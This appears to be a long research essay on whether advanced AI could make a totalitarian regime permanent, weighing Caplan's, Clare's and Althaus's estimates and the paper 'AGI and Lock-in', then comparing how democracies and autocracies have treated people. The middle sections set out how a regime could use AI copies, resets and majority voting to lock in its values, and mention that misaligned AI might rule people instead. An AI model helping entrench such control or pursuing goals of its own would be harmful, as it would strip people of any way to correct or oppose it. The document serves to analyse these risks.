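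A world government would not face the dilemma. It would have no rival to fall behind, its officials would have no richer country to envy, and nobody could invade it. Caplan therefore saw danger in any technology that helps solve the problem of succession and in any political movement towards world government. He also warned that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could lead people to create such a government.

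An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, cited in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), seems to count against the emphasis on succession. It found that if nobody aged, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, evidently because most lose power for other reasons first. But Sandberg's average covers dictators of every kind and measures only how long they rule, whereas Caplan was writing about a few totalitarian regimes whose founders were secure enough to die in office, and about what happened to the ideology afterwards. They could both be right, in which case a cure for ageing would do little to prolong the typical dictator's rule but would greatly prolong the rule of a dictator as secure as Stalin.

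Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more, a figure he repeated in a later Econlib post. The estimate excludes totalitarian regimes that rule only one large country, and it doesn't require the world government to be permanent. It also isn't specifically about AI. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, it comes to about 0.5 per cent per century.

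Caplan also estimated that the probability would drop to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall during the thousand years, and rise to 25 per cent if it fell to one. The other conditions he considered made much less difference. For instance, cheap genetic screening for personality would raise the figure to 10 per cent if governments regulated it extensively and lower it to 3 per cent if parents were free to choose. The 5 per cent estimate is mostly a judgement about how likely the world is to unite under one government. Caplan admitted that all of these numbers are largely guesswork.

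### How low does the risk of collapse have to be?

If a regime has the same chance *h* of collapsing every year, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. Its half-life, the time by which it has a 50% chance of having collapsed, is roughly 0.69/*h* years.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | Practically zero | Practically zero |
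| 1% | 69 years | 1 in 23,000 | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 90% | Practically zero |
| 0.0001% | 690,000 years | 99.9% | 37% |

A regime would be permanent only if its yearly risk of ending were very close to zero. A yearly risk of 1 per cent gives a half-life close to the lifespan of the Soviet Union. With a risk a hundred times lower, a regime would probably last longer than recorded history has so far. That would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, but the regime would still almost certainly be gone within a million years.

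Making a dictatorship permanent also requires a remedy for every cause of collapse, because the risks add up. If war, revolt and succession each had a 0.5 per cent chance of ending a regime in any year, the regime would have an even chance of lasting about 46 years. If AI removed the risks from revolt and succession but not from war, the regime would still have only an even chance of lasting about 140 years.

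Past regimes can't show how low a dictatorship's risk of collapse might go. North Korea's regime has lasted 78 years, but one with a 1 per cent yearly risk of collapse would have a 46 per cent chance of lasting that long, and one with a 3 per cent risk would still have a 9 per cent chance. Among so many autocracies, a few would have survived this long by luck.

The yearly risk of collapse doesn't have to be near zero at the start, however. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a ruling group could first make itself safe for a few decades, then use that time to make itself safe for a few centuries, and so on. If the yearly risk were 1 per cent in the first century and halved in every century after that, the regime would have about a 13 per cent chance of never collapsing.

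### How AI could hold a regime's values fixed

*AGI and Lock-in* is the most detailed argument that the risk could fall this far. It assumes AGI but does not rely on superintelligence.

The argument starts with the claim that AI could preserve a ruling group's values more fully than writing can. Writing records only a small part of what people thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would say about a technology invented last year. An AI system could learn the group's values in great detail, discuss thousands of difficult cases with its members, and answer new questions on their behalf after they died. If it ever became possible to copy a human brain into a computer, the members could even store their own minds.

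Digital storage can also be almost free of errors. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping before the next check. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the value that most of them share, the chance of a wrong bit falls to about 3 in a million. With five copies, it is 1 in 100 million. More efficient methods exist, and keeping copies in many different places would protect the information against fires and earthquakes. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy it.

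Next, someone has to apply the stored values to situations that the people who wrote them never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original AI to judge each important question as it arises. The fresh copy's views have had no time to change. But it has to learn what has happened since its creation, and how it learns this could influence its verdict. The regime could therefore brief several copies in different ways, have them compare their conclusions, and treat any disagreement as a warning.

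The AI systems that carry out these judgements are a harder problem, because they must work in the world for long periods and learn as they go. Learning can change what a person values, and the same may be true of AI. The regime could regularly reset its systems to a state it had already tested. Where that was impractical, it could have less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones, or give the same decision to many systems and follow the majority. If some argument kept causing loyal systems to doubt the regime, it could ban the argument. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophy, and even all technological progress, so that nothing new arose.

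All of this depends on solving the alignment problem, at least in part. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime would need to solve only an easier version of it. Human-level systems would be enough, and the regime could accept slow, expensive safety methods because it could stop anyone else from using faster ones. If the regime failed to align its AI systems, its subjects would probably still not be free, because AI systems with goals of their own might rule them instead.

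Finally, the regime has to survive attacks and natural disasters. Finnveden and colleagues consider a regime that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could spread copies of its AI and equipment across the Earth, and keep power sources that would work even if an asteroid or volcano filled the sky with dust. It could also produce loyal AI systems that far outnumbered people, and easily use them to watch anyone who might build a terrible weapon, found a rival power or try to leave for another planet. The researchers think such a regime could probably last until it met a stronger alien civilisation or ran out of usable resources.

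### What they do not claim

*AGI and Lock-in* is about what would be possible and says little about how likely it is. It argues that an institution could last for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. That condition is the paper's most important assumption, and whether one dictator could get into that position is a separate question. Finnveden and colleagues also don't claim that such stability would be possible as soon as AGI exists, since the right kind of AI might take longer to develop.

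In "AGI and Lock-in", Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman are confident that an AI-run institution could preserve information and, if it were already dominant, defend itself. They are less sure that its AI systems would stay loyal, because they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They think a regime could more easily last millions of years on Earth than trillions, because in the first case it could stagnate completely. They also accept that very few people might want to create an institution whose goals they could never change.

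In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill summarises his later paper on "persistent path-dependence", meaning that early events have permanent effects. MacAskill includes the same kind of AI-enforced constitution, and compares it to letting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton decide cases in place of the Supreme Court. He also describes several other ways the future could become fixed, some of which need no central enforcer.

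Immortality would stop new generations from replacing old ones. New minds could also be designed. Most future beings will probably be AIs, and whoever creates them will be able to choose their preferences. Parents may be able to do something similar for their children, and people might alter themselves, so that a zealot could choose never to doubt again. These possibilities matter for Caplan's argument because totalitarian governments tried to remake human nature through terror and largely failed, and their leaders' successors turned out to be opportunists. A regime that could design its own citizens and officials might not need terror to make people loyal, or luck to get committed successors.

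Defence could also become permanently easier than attack, particularly between distant star systems, so whoever first settled a region could keep it forever. MacAskill isn't very confident that any of this will happen. But he thinks there is a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will begin within ten years. If it does, he expects many of these mechanisms to arrive soon afterwards.

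### From 1 in 30,000 to more than 1 in 100

Clare has published two estimates of the chance of stable totalitarianism. The first appears in a discussion under David Althaus's *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. Clare replaced that estimate with one about a hundred times higher after readers responded to the profile.

| | Clare's original estimate | Clare's revised estimate |
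|---|---|---|
| First factor | Someone invents AI that gives its controller a decisive edge: 10% | New technology makes permanent rule technically possible: 25% |
| Second factor | A totalitarian state invents it first, or the first state to do so becomes totalitarian: 3% | A leader or group tries to use it for that purpose: 25% |
| Third factor | The state uses it to make its rule perpetual: 1% | They gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed: 5% |
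| Result | 0.003%, about 1 in 30,000 | 0.3%, about 1 in 330 |

The 3 per cent in the original estimate is the chance that the state leading in AI is totalitarian or becomes so. Many political scientists would not call China totalitarian today, so the figure is not as low as it looks to anyone who expects China to have a good chance of leading in AI. The 1 per cent reflects how hard it would be to make such a regime permanent. Even with the best AI, a dictator would have to solve hard technical problems, defeat fierce resistance and anticipate every later change that could bring the regime down. Clare gives no calculation for the 1 per cent, and one reader asked how anyone could justify it.

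The revised estimate covers roughly the next century. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), Clare puts the chance at "much less than 1%", partly because he expects the rest of the world to fight back.

Althaus, who writes about malevolent leaders and fanatical ideologies, was replying to the original figure. He agreed that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or even most of humanity's future. But he thought there might be a more than 1 per cent chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would permanently control a significant part of it and cause enormous suffering there.

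His first reason was that autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela do to some extent now, whereas Clare expects other countries to unite against a totalitarian superpower. He also noted that autocracies control perhaps 20 to 25 per cent of the world economy and might end up with a similar share of the future if nothing changed. They might keep that share permanently if defence is easier than attack or if democracies are unwilling to intervene. Finally, he argued that fanatics may not abandon their beliefs when a very capable AI shows them to be false. Some might regard giving up their faith as the greatest possible evil and order the AI to change the world to fit their beliefs.

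Althaus is therefore estimating the chance of a different event. A regime that only has to hold its own territory doesn't need a decisive edge, and it doesn't have to be first because it can copy, buy or steal the technology later. Clare's first two factors should therefore reduce the estimate much less. But even if both were 100 per cent, the original calculation would give only 1 per cent. To get a higher figure, Althaus must also think that a regime with the right AI would have more than a 1 in 100 chance of making its rule permanent.

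Most of the disagreement is about that third factor, which *AGI and Lock-in* addresses directly. If a totalitarian state whose AI gave it a decisive edge had an even chance of making its rule permanent, Clare's other original numbers would give 0.15 per cent, or about 1 in 670. The result could be much higher if the state didn't need a decisive edge. For example, a 50 per cent chance that some large autocracy acquires suitable AI, a 50 per cent chance that it tries to rule forever and a 10 per cent chance that it succeeds would give 2.5 per cent. These numbers are arbitrary, but nobody has much better estimates.

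Clare's revised estimate seems to leave out one form of stable totalitarianism listed in the profile, the permanent loss of a single large country. The profile notes that such a country's rulers could get the technology second-hand, but the calculation still requires a decisive advantage over rivals.

### What could still bring such a regime down?

Rival states are the most obvious threat to a permanent dictatorship. No totalitarian state has come close to ruling the world, and even the British Empire at its peak held only about a quarter of the world's land and people. As long as other powers exist, a regime cannot safely stop its own technological progress, so it loses one of the best protections against drifting values. Its officials will also keep hearing about life elsewhere, as the officials Caplan describes did.

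A dictatorship with rivals would not necessarily collapse. North Korea has survived for decades beside a much richer and freer neighbour. If attack became hopeless, several regimes could remain in place indefinitely. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that hostile powers might jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise, so that none of them could fall through war. A reader of MacAskill's summary raised the opposite possibility, that immortal institutions with conflicting values might fight and evolve without ever reaching a stable state. Which of these happens depends largely on whether defence is easier than attack.

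Autocracies may also fall out with one another. A commenter replying to Althaus thought today's authoritarian partners share no ideology and would drift apart if American power declined, as the victors of the Second World War split into two blocs. Althaus answered that a common hatred of Western democracy could hold them together. Both agree that the partners depend on a common opponent, so their partnership seems a weak basis for predicting who will control a quarter of the future.

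The regime's own elite could be more dangerous to a dictator than foreigners. A dictator might want an AI to rule in his name after he dies. If the AI takes command of the army while he is alive, it could remove him. If it doesn't, the generals and engineers could switch it off after his death. Rulers have faced the same problem with human heirs. Plotters in an automated state would also need fewer accomplices, since a handful of engineers with secret access might be enough. A successful plot would replace the ruler and perhaps the values stored in the AI, but it wouldn't necessarily free the population.

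These dangers are greatest during the handover, before the system has been shown to be reliable. *AGI and Lock-in* mostly skips that period, because it starts with an institution whose founders have already agreed and whose AI already works. A dictatorship might have to survive decades of ordinary political intrigue before it reached that point.

Drift could continue after the handover. Majority voting protects against random errors much better than against errors that every copy shares. If a hundred independent systems each have a 1 per cent chance of misjudging a case, the majority will almost never be wrong, but if they all came from the same training and have the same hidden flaw, a hundred votes are no better than one. Finnveden and colleagues recommend varying the systems' backgrounds and testing them constantly, which would help. But even a small chance of a flaw that nobody thought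 to test for could push the yearly risk above one in a million.

Zou (2025) goes further in *Why Totalitarian Regimes Fall*, proposing a general law that a government will inevitably break down if it centralises information too much and suppresses feedback. Zou's examples include the Nazi collapse and the last decades of the Soviet Union. But Nazi Germany lost a war against stronger enemies, and Soviet leaders could compare their economy with those of richer countries. A world regime could make terrible mistakes for centuries if nobody could exploit them.

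### Democracies and companies could do it too

Democracies could use all of this machinery too. Finnveden and colleagues list ensuring that future decisions are made democratically as one of its uses, and MacAskill's example is the American constitution. A democracy might use AI to guarantee basic rights or free elections forever while leaving everything else open to change. Some permanent rules of this kind may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in something worse. Rich democracies have also been much more durable than most autocracies, so a democracy might have less instability to remove.

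A company, or a faction that had captured a democratic government, could use the same tools. Clare says stable totalitarianism could begin with the collapse of a democracy or the gradual corruption of an international body that countries had created for good reasons. Caplan's conditional estimate of 25 per cent applies if the number of independent countries falls to one, whatever kind of government unites them, so it also covers a democracy that wins a decisive advantage. A democratic superpower that took control of the world to keep it safe from dangerous AI would remove the outside competition that he thinks has helped to bring tyrannies down.

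The comparative premise therefore depends on how much more likely permanent tyranny is under authoritarian control than under democratic control, and none of these estimates measures this. Suppose, again with arbitrary numbers, that a government with a decisive advantage has a 40 per cent chance of becoming or remaining totalitarian if it is authoritarian, and a 10 per cent chance if it is democratic. If a totalitarian state with that advantage has a 1 per cent chance of making its rule permanent, as in Clare's original estimate, the probabilities of permanent tyranny are 0.4 and 0.1 per cent, a gap of 0.3 percentage points. If it has a 50 per cent chance, the probabilities are 20 and 5 per cent, a gap of 15 percentage points.

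## Have democracies treated people better than autocracies?

The best evidence on how a dominant government would treat people is how governments have treated them so far. *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?* (Doucette 2024) reports that researchers have published more than 1,100 cross-country studies of democracy's effects since 2000. Overall, they suggest that democracies treat their own citizens better than autocracies do. Democracies' treatment of foreigners has been much more mixed, and most people would be foreigners to a state that dominated the world. Americans make up about 4 per cent of humanity, and Chinese citizens about 17 per cent.

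### Mass killing

The political scientist R. J. Rummel produced the best-known figures on killing by governments. His *Democracy, Power, Genocide, and Mass Murder* (1995) attributed nearly 170 million deaths between 1900 and 1987 to "democide", which covers genocide, massacres, extrajudicial executions and similar killings. The best predictor of democide was how much power the regime had, on a scale from democratic to totalitarian, followed by how often it was involved in war or rebellion. Ethnic diversity, culture, education and economic development did not explain where democide happened.

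These totals are rough because estimates for the largest episodes differ by millions. Rummel later raised the total to 262 million, adding 38 million for the famine in Mao's China and 50 million for colonial rule. The colonial figure complicates the argument because several colonial powers were democracies at home.

In *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (2006), Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat also took income into account. They collected 163 mass killings that other scholars had identified in 71 countries between 1820 and 1998, excluding victims of international wars. They matched the killings to each country's income and its score on Polity, a dataset that rates the openness of political systems from 0 to 10. The most democratic quarter of the sample accounted for 0.1 per cent of the deaths, while governments in the less democratic half killed an estimated 70 million people.

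The difference is smaller if one counts episodes instead of deaths. The table shows the share of country-decades (one country during one decade) with at least one mass killing, with the number of country-decades in brackets.

| | Least democratic quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most democratic quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | 28% (105) | 24% (86) | 15% (40) | 33% (3) |
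| Second quarter | 15% (71) | 13% (83) | 19% (70) | 44% (9) |
| Third quarter | 13% (48) | 25% (51) | 31% (85) | 12% (50) |
| Richest quarter | 11% (36) | 11% (18) | 13% (31) | 4% (148) |

Countries that were both rich and highly democratic did best. Poor, highly democratic countries were so rare that their percentages mean little. After adjusting for income, Easterly and colleagues found that only a perfect democracy score of 10 for the whole decade reliably made mass killing less likely. It lowered the probability, which averaged 17 per cent, by 11 percentage points.

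Gaps in the data probably make autocracies look better than they were. A dictatorship might hide massacres that a free press would report. The data also leave out both Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge and the Rwandan genocide of 1994, because figures on income or democracy were missing.

Five episodes in China, the Soviet Union and Germany caused 71 per cent of the deaths in the dataset. Three took place under Stalin, Hitler and Mao, and the other two in China during long periods of civil war. Most autocracies never killed on anything like this scale. The huge difference in deaths between autocracies and democracies therefore depends on a few catastrophes, which makes it hard to say how likely another one is.

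### Famine

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a reasonably free press. Governments can usually prevent famine cheaply, for example by paying people to work on public projects so they can buy food. A government that faces elections and critical newspapers has a strong reason to prevent famine, and it also learns of the danger early from the newspapers.

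India and China are the usual examples when comparing famine under democracy and autocracy. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, but India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947, despite serious droughts. In China, tens of millions starved between 1959 and 1961, while frightened local officials reported record harvests.

Whether Sen's claim is true depends partly on definitions. People died in food crises in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, although both countries had elected governments. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer, who tested the claim statistically, argued that even an elected government may find it politically rational to do little when famine threatens only a small part of the population. They still expected fewer deaths in democracies, and their results supported this.

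Democracies have done less about ordinary hunger, which rarely makes headlines. In *What Democracy Does . . . And Does Not Do*, a review of research on regimes and welfare, Tudor (2025) reports that democracies have no clear advantage in preventing child malnutrition.

### Torture and political imprisonment

Becoming somewhat more democratic may not make a government less repressive. Bueno de Mesquita, Downs and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Thinking Inside the Box*, using data from 1976 to 2001. They compared each country's institutions with its score five years later on the Political Terror Scale, which runs from 1, where torture is rare and the rule of law is secure, to 5, where terror extends to the whole population. Their main analysis covered 1,384 country-years and adjusted for population, war and earlier terror.

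A higher overall democracy score did not significantly predict less repression, and neither did crossing the threshold at which researchers usually call a country democratic. Repression fell reliably only when a country reached the top of the scale, with firm limits on the executive and fully competitive parties. Countries that held competitive elections without these protections may even have done worse.

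Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues attribute the threshold to accountability, since rulers gain little from persecuting rivals who may soon be able to persecute them. The political scientist Christian Davenport, whose work they discuss, also emphasises accountability, and adds that democratic systems can block a minority that wants to use force. But countries tend to reach the top step on several measures at once, so the study can't establish precisely which institution is responsible.

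If there is such a threshold, a country could lose much of its protection against repression while still holding competitive elections, so knowing that it is a democracy wouldn't be enough. The *Democracy Report* recently downgraded the United States to an electoral democracy, but this doesn't show that the country has fallen below the threshold, because the report uses a different scale.

### Health and wealth

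Fewer infants die in democracies. Tudor cites a global study covering 1962 to 2002, in which democracies had 17 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births than comparable autocracies. Researchers studying sub-Saharan Africa used a stronger method, comparing babies born to the same mother before and after democratisation. Deaths fell where multiparty elections brought in a new leader but not where the incumbent won.

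Tudor names two prominent studies that disagree, both involving the political scientist Michael Ross. Ross argued that earlier datasets had tended to leave out autocracies with good health records, which made autocracies look worse than they should. But some good records may be false. Cuba, for example, reports very low infant mortality but suspiciously many deaths just before birth compared with deaths just after.

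The evidence on economic growth is more contested. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic after an economic slump, so an ordinary recovery could look like a benefit of democracy. The paper therefore adjusted for each country's recent income and permanent characteristics. It estimated that democratisation left a country's income per person about 20 per cent higher after 25 years than it would otherwise have been, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

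*Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness* (Eberhardt, 2022) let the effect of democracy differ between countries and found an average of only 10 per cent. *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita, 2025) found that democracy has reduced growth in this century, and attributed this to populism and protectionism. The reduction also appears in satellite measurements of light at night, so dictatorships' exaggerated growth figures can't fully explain it.

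Doucette doubts that such data can settle the question. He randomly paired the economic history of one country with the political history of another, which removed any real connection between the two. He then added an artificial benefit of democracy and checked how often the standard method detected it. The benefit had to be about 16 per cent of income for the method to detect it four times out of five. For civil war, democracy would have to reduce the risk of an outbreak by at least 80 per cent. Studies of smaller effects will often miss them, and those that find a significant effect may greatly exaggerate its size. The same problem probably affects much of the research on killing and repression, so the failure to find a benefit from partial democracy is weak evidence that there is none.

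Wealth and geography also make the comparison harder. Rich countries are more often democratic, but they also have better hospitals and fewer civil wars. Adjusting for income helps, but if democracy makes a country richer, the adjustment also removes part of democracy's real benefit. Neighbouring countries tend to democratise together, and they also share trade, diseases and wars. Acemoglu and colleagues used these regional waves of democratisation to estimate democracy's effect on growth. They tried to separate this effect from that of economic shocks that hit a whole region, but they may not have removed every such influence.

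Autocracies also differ from one another more than democracies do. Tudor reports that in every decade since the 1960s, autocracies have been overrepresented among both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing economies. Those with well-organised ruling parties tend to do best. China's ruling party has presided over both the deadliest famine in history and one of the greatest reductions in poverty, so an average across autocracies is a poor guide to what that party would do next.

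This spread would matter more if one government dominated the world. With about 90 autocracies, a disastrous ruler ruins one country and leaves the others intact. A single world government could fall anywhere in the same range, and no other government could step in if it turned out badly.

### War and foreign civilians

Democracies very rarely fight each other. Tudor writes that none has declared war on another since the Second World War, although scholars dispute particular cases. Voters, legislatures and courts can restrain a leader who wants a war, and accountability to civil society seems to matter most. But for much of this period most democracies were allies against the Soviet Union, which gave them another reason not to fight each other.

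Democracies are at least as likely as other states to fight autocracies. Rummel, in *Democracies Are Less Warlike Than Other Regimes*, objects to counting a war in which a country loses a few dozen people the same as one in which it loses millions. He argues that democracies fight less severe wars, measured by deaths. Valentino, Huth and Croco (2010), in *Bear Any Burden?*, also found that highly democratic states lost significantly fewer of their own soldiers and civilians in the interstate wars of 1900 to 2005. They attribute this to pressure from citizens, whose lives are at risk in a war.

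Enemy civilians can't apply that pressure. Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, studied interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants. Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, examined the same period and concluded that regime type did little to explain which states targeted civilians. They also found no evidence that treaties on the laws of war protected civilians from deliberate attack.

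A leader who fears losing office over casualties may prefer bombing or starving enemy cities to sending more soldiers. Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, found that states in the interstate wars of 1816 to 2003 were more likely to attack civilians when they grew desperate in a long and costly war, as Britain did when it used a naval blockade to starve Germany in the First World War. They were also more likely to do so when they intended to annex territory, since the people who lived there might rebel.

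These results do not show that autocracies are safer for foreigners than democracies are. The 50,000-death threshold puts a bombing campaign in the same category as the killing of millions. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, the great majority of them from other countries, and no democracy in the twentieth century did anything comparable. Powerful democracies have also had the resources to fight many long wars with large air forces, which may explain part of what Downes found.

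Downes's explanation suggests that a democracy with a decisive advantage may have less reason to target civilians. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, he argues that the United States did not target civilians in the Gulf War of 1991 or the invasion of Iraq in 2003, though civilians died, because it could win quickly without doing so. A country with far better AI might be in the same position. A close race between two nuclear powers would be much more likely to produce the desperation he describes. A winner that wanted to rule foreign territory, whatever its form of government, would have the other motive he gives for targeting civilians.

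### Colonies, covert operations and the atomic bomb

In the nineteenth century, countries that were more democratic tended to commit more mass killings. Easterly and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between democracy and mass killing in that century and −0.16 in the twentieth. They attribute the earlier figure to colonial conquest by countries that were relatively rich and democratic for their time. They add that the victims of most massacres by democracies could not vote, whether they lived in a distant colony or, like Native Americans, in territory the democracy claimed.

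Colonial history shows that a people can govern themselves at home for generations while ruling others brutally. Autocracies had colonies too, and Germany under the Kaiser committed genocide in what is now Namibia.

Covert intervention lets a government act abroad without answering to its own voters. In 1953 American and British agents helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, and the shah then ruled as an autocrat until 1979. In 1954 the CIA organised the removal of Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz. A civil war that began there in 1960 killed about 200,000 people. The finding that democracies do not fight each other leaves out such operations because they do not count as wars between states. The Soviet Union also overthrew governments it disliked, and sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

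The United States, a democracy, is the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war. Its two bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945, most of them civilians. In a Gallup poll that August, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombings, so elections would have been unlikely to prevent them.

For the next four years, no other country had the bomb. The United States did not use it again, even when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. This monopoly is the closest any democracy has come to a decisive strategic advantage, and American restraint is somewhat reassuring. But the early American stockpile was small and the Soviet army was very large, so the advantage may not have been decisive. No autocracy has ever had a nuclear monopoly, so there is no autocratic case to compare this with.

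The occupation of Germany after 1945 is a better comparison, because both kinds of government ruled parts of the same defeated country. Within ten years, the United States, Britain and France had helped turn their zones into a sovereign democracy. The Soviet Union set up a one-party state in its zone, used tanks against protesters there in 1953, and kept that state in place until 1989. Differences in culture or wealth can't easily explain the different outcomes, since the two populations had belonged to one country. The occupation is probably the strongest piece of evidence that foreigners do better under a democratic winner. However, the western powers wanted German help against the Soviet Union, and a winner without rivals would not have that reason to treat foreigners well.

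### Who protects outsiders?

Rummel's explanation for democide implies that democracy protects foreigners less than citizens. In *Statistics of Democide*, he writes that rulers are least likely to kill when they "must answer to the very people they might murder", and an American president answers to Americans, not to foreigners. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly argue that a leader who needs the support of many people has to provide benefits that everyone shares, while a leader who needs only a few supporters can secure their loyalty with privileges. Neither leader needs the support of foreigners. The good domestic record of democracies may therefore be weak evidence of how they would treat the rest of the world.

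Democracies have still shown some restraint towards people without votes. *Welcome Guests, or Inescapable Victims?* (Wallace 2012) examined the treatment of prisoners in interstate wars since 1898 and found that democracies abused them less. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) found that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty on the laws of war if they had ratified it, while ratification made no difference to how other states behaved. Prisoners may fare better than enemy civilians because a captured soldier is no longer a threat, whereas bombing a city may look like a way to win.

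Part of this restraint depends on whether the other side can retaliate. Morrow found that treaties worked better when both sides had ratified them, because each could then enforce the rules by retaliating. A state that had overpowered all its rivals could break its promises without fear of retaliation, so only its own norms and institutions would protect outsiders.

Those institutions can work, but slowly. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo as his private property while violence, hunger and disease killed millions. After missionaries, journalists and a British consul exposed the atrocities, Belgium took the colony from him in 1908, though forced labour continued. After 2001, the United States tortured foreign prisoners at secret sites and held others at Guantánamo Bay, where officials expected American courts to have little authority. Some had been held there for more than six years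 when the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the Guantánamo prisoners could challenge their detention.

In each of these cases, outsiders depended on people inside a democracy who learned what was happening, were free to object and had somewhere to take their complaint. People in an autocracy usually have neither the freedom to object nor anywhere to complain. Foreigners therefore have some reason to prefer a democracy, but they have to rely on its citizens' conscience, which protects them much less dependably than a vote would.

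### A state that does not need its people

Every government in these datasets needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Advanced AI could remove that need, which makes the past a less reliable guide to how governments would treat their citizens, as well as foreigners.

Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, treat mass killing as a calculated choice. They count about fifty episodes of mass killing and forced displacement since the Second World War, and observe that most were carefully planned and served no military purpose. In their model, a group that destroys its rivals no longer has to share the country's wealth with them, but it loses whatever they would have produced. Killing is therefore more tempting where wealth comes from natural resources and labour produces little. Easterly and colleagues note that economic development makes each worker more valuable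 but also makes killing easier. If AI did most of the work, it could make killing easier still while removing the economic reason to keep people alive.

Oil states partly test how rulers treat people whose taxes they don't need, because these rulers can live on oil revenue instead. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has shared the proceeds widely. Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship, and most of its people stayed poor while the ruling family became very rich. But several Gulf monarchies hardly need their citizens' taxes and still give them generous housing, health care and jobs. They treat the migrant workers who do much of the labour far worse. So some autocrats look after people they don't need, but mainly those they regard as their own. Even these rulers depend on loyal soldiers and officials, but a ruler with advanced AI might not need them.

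Greater security could also remove some reasons to kill. Rummel found that governments involved in war or rebellion killed more people, as did Easterly and colleagues, and a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have less to fear. Chae argues in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* that weak armies kill civilians partly because their soldiers are desperate, poorly controlled and unable to tell rebels from bystanders. A more capable army can avoid such killings, but it can also kill more people if the government wants them dead. Lacina found in *Explaining the Severity of Civil Wars* that democracy was more strongly linked to fewer battle deaths than military strength or economic development was.

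How a ruler with advanced AI treated people would then depend much more on what the ruler wanted. A dictator who had killed mainly to stay in power might stop killing. But Hitler kept murdering Jews when Germany badly needed workers, and the Khmer Rouge killed educated people whose skills their country could not replace. The need for other people's labour only weakly restrained rulers like these, and AI would remove that restraint.

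## How have democracies used surveillance and AI against people?

Elected governments have also spied on their own citizens, sometimes illegally and for many years. Defenders of democracy usually reply that a free press, courts and legislatures eventually expose and stop such abuses, while an autocracy can continue them. The United States is a good test of this defence because it leads in AI and many of its secret programmes have become public.

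### COINTELPRO

Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran a secret programme called COINTELPRO to disrupt political groups that its director, J. Edgar Hoover, considered dangerous. Congress had never authorised the programme, which began with the Communist Party and spread to civil rights organisations, Black nationalists, the Ku Klux Klan and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents took more than 2,000 actions, which included forging letters to break up marriages, getting people sacked and stirring up violence between rival groups. In 1964 they sent Martin Luther King recordings from his hotel rooms, with an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself.

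The FBI's COINTELPRO programme came to light after activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and sent its files to newspapers. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, shut the programme down the following month. A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, and found that FBI headquarters held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files and that the CIA had opened nearly 250,000 letters. New rules for the FBI followed in 1976, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which required a warrant from a special court for most intelligence wiretaps inside the country.

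Hardly anyone went to prison. In 1980 a jury convicted two senior FBI officials of authorising illegal break-ins, but President Reagan pardoned both within months.

### Phone records and warrantless wiretaps

After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of almost every phone call to, from or within the United States. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The programme relied at first on the president's own authority and, from 2006, on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records "relevant" to an investigation. Officials secretly interpreted "relevant" to cover essentially all domestic call records, because a few might prove useful one day. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two civil-liberties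 groups, notes that one of the law's main drafters rejected this reading once it became public.

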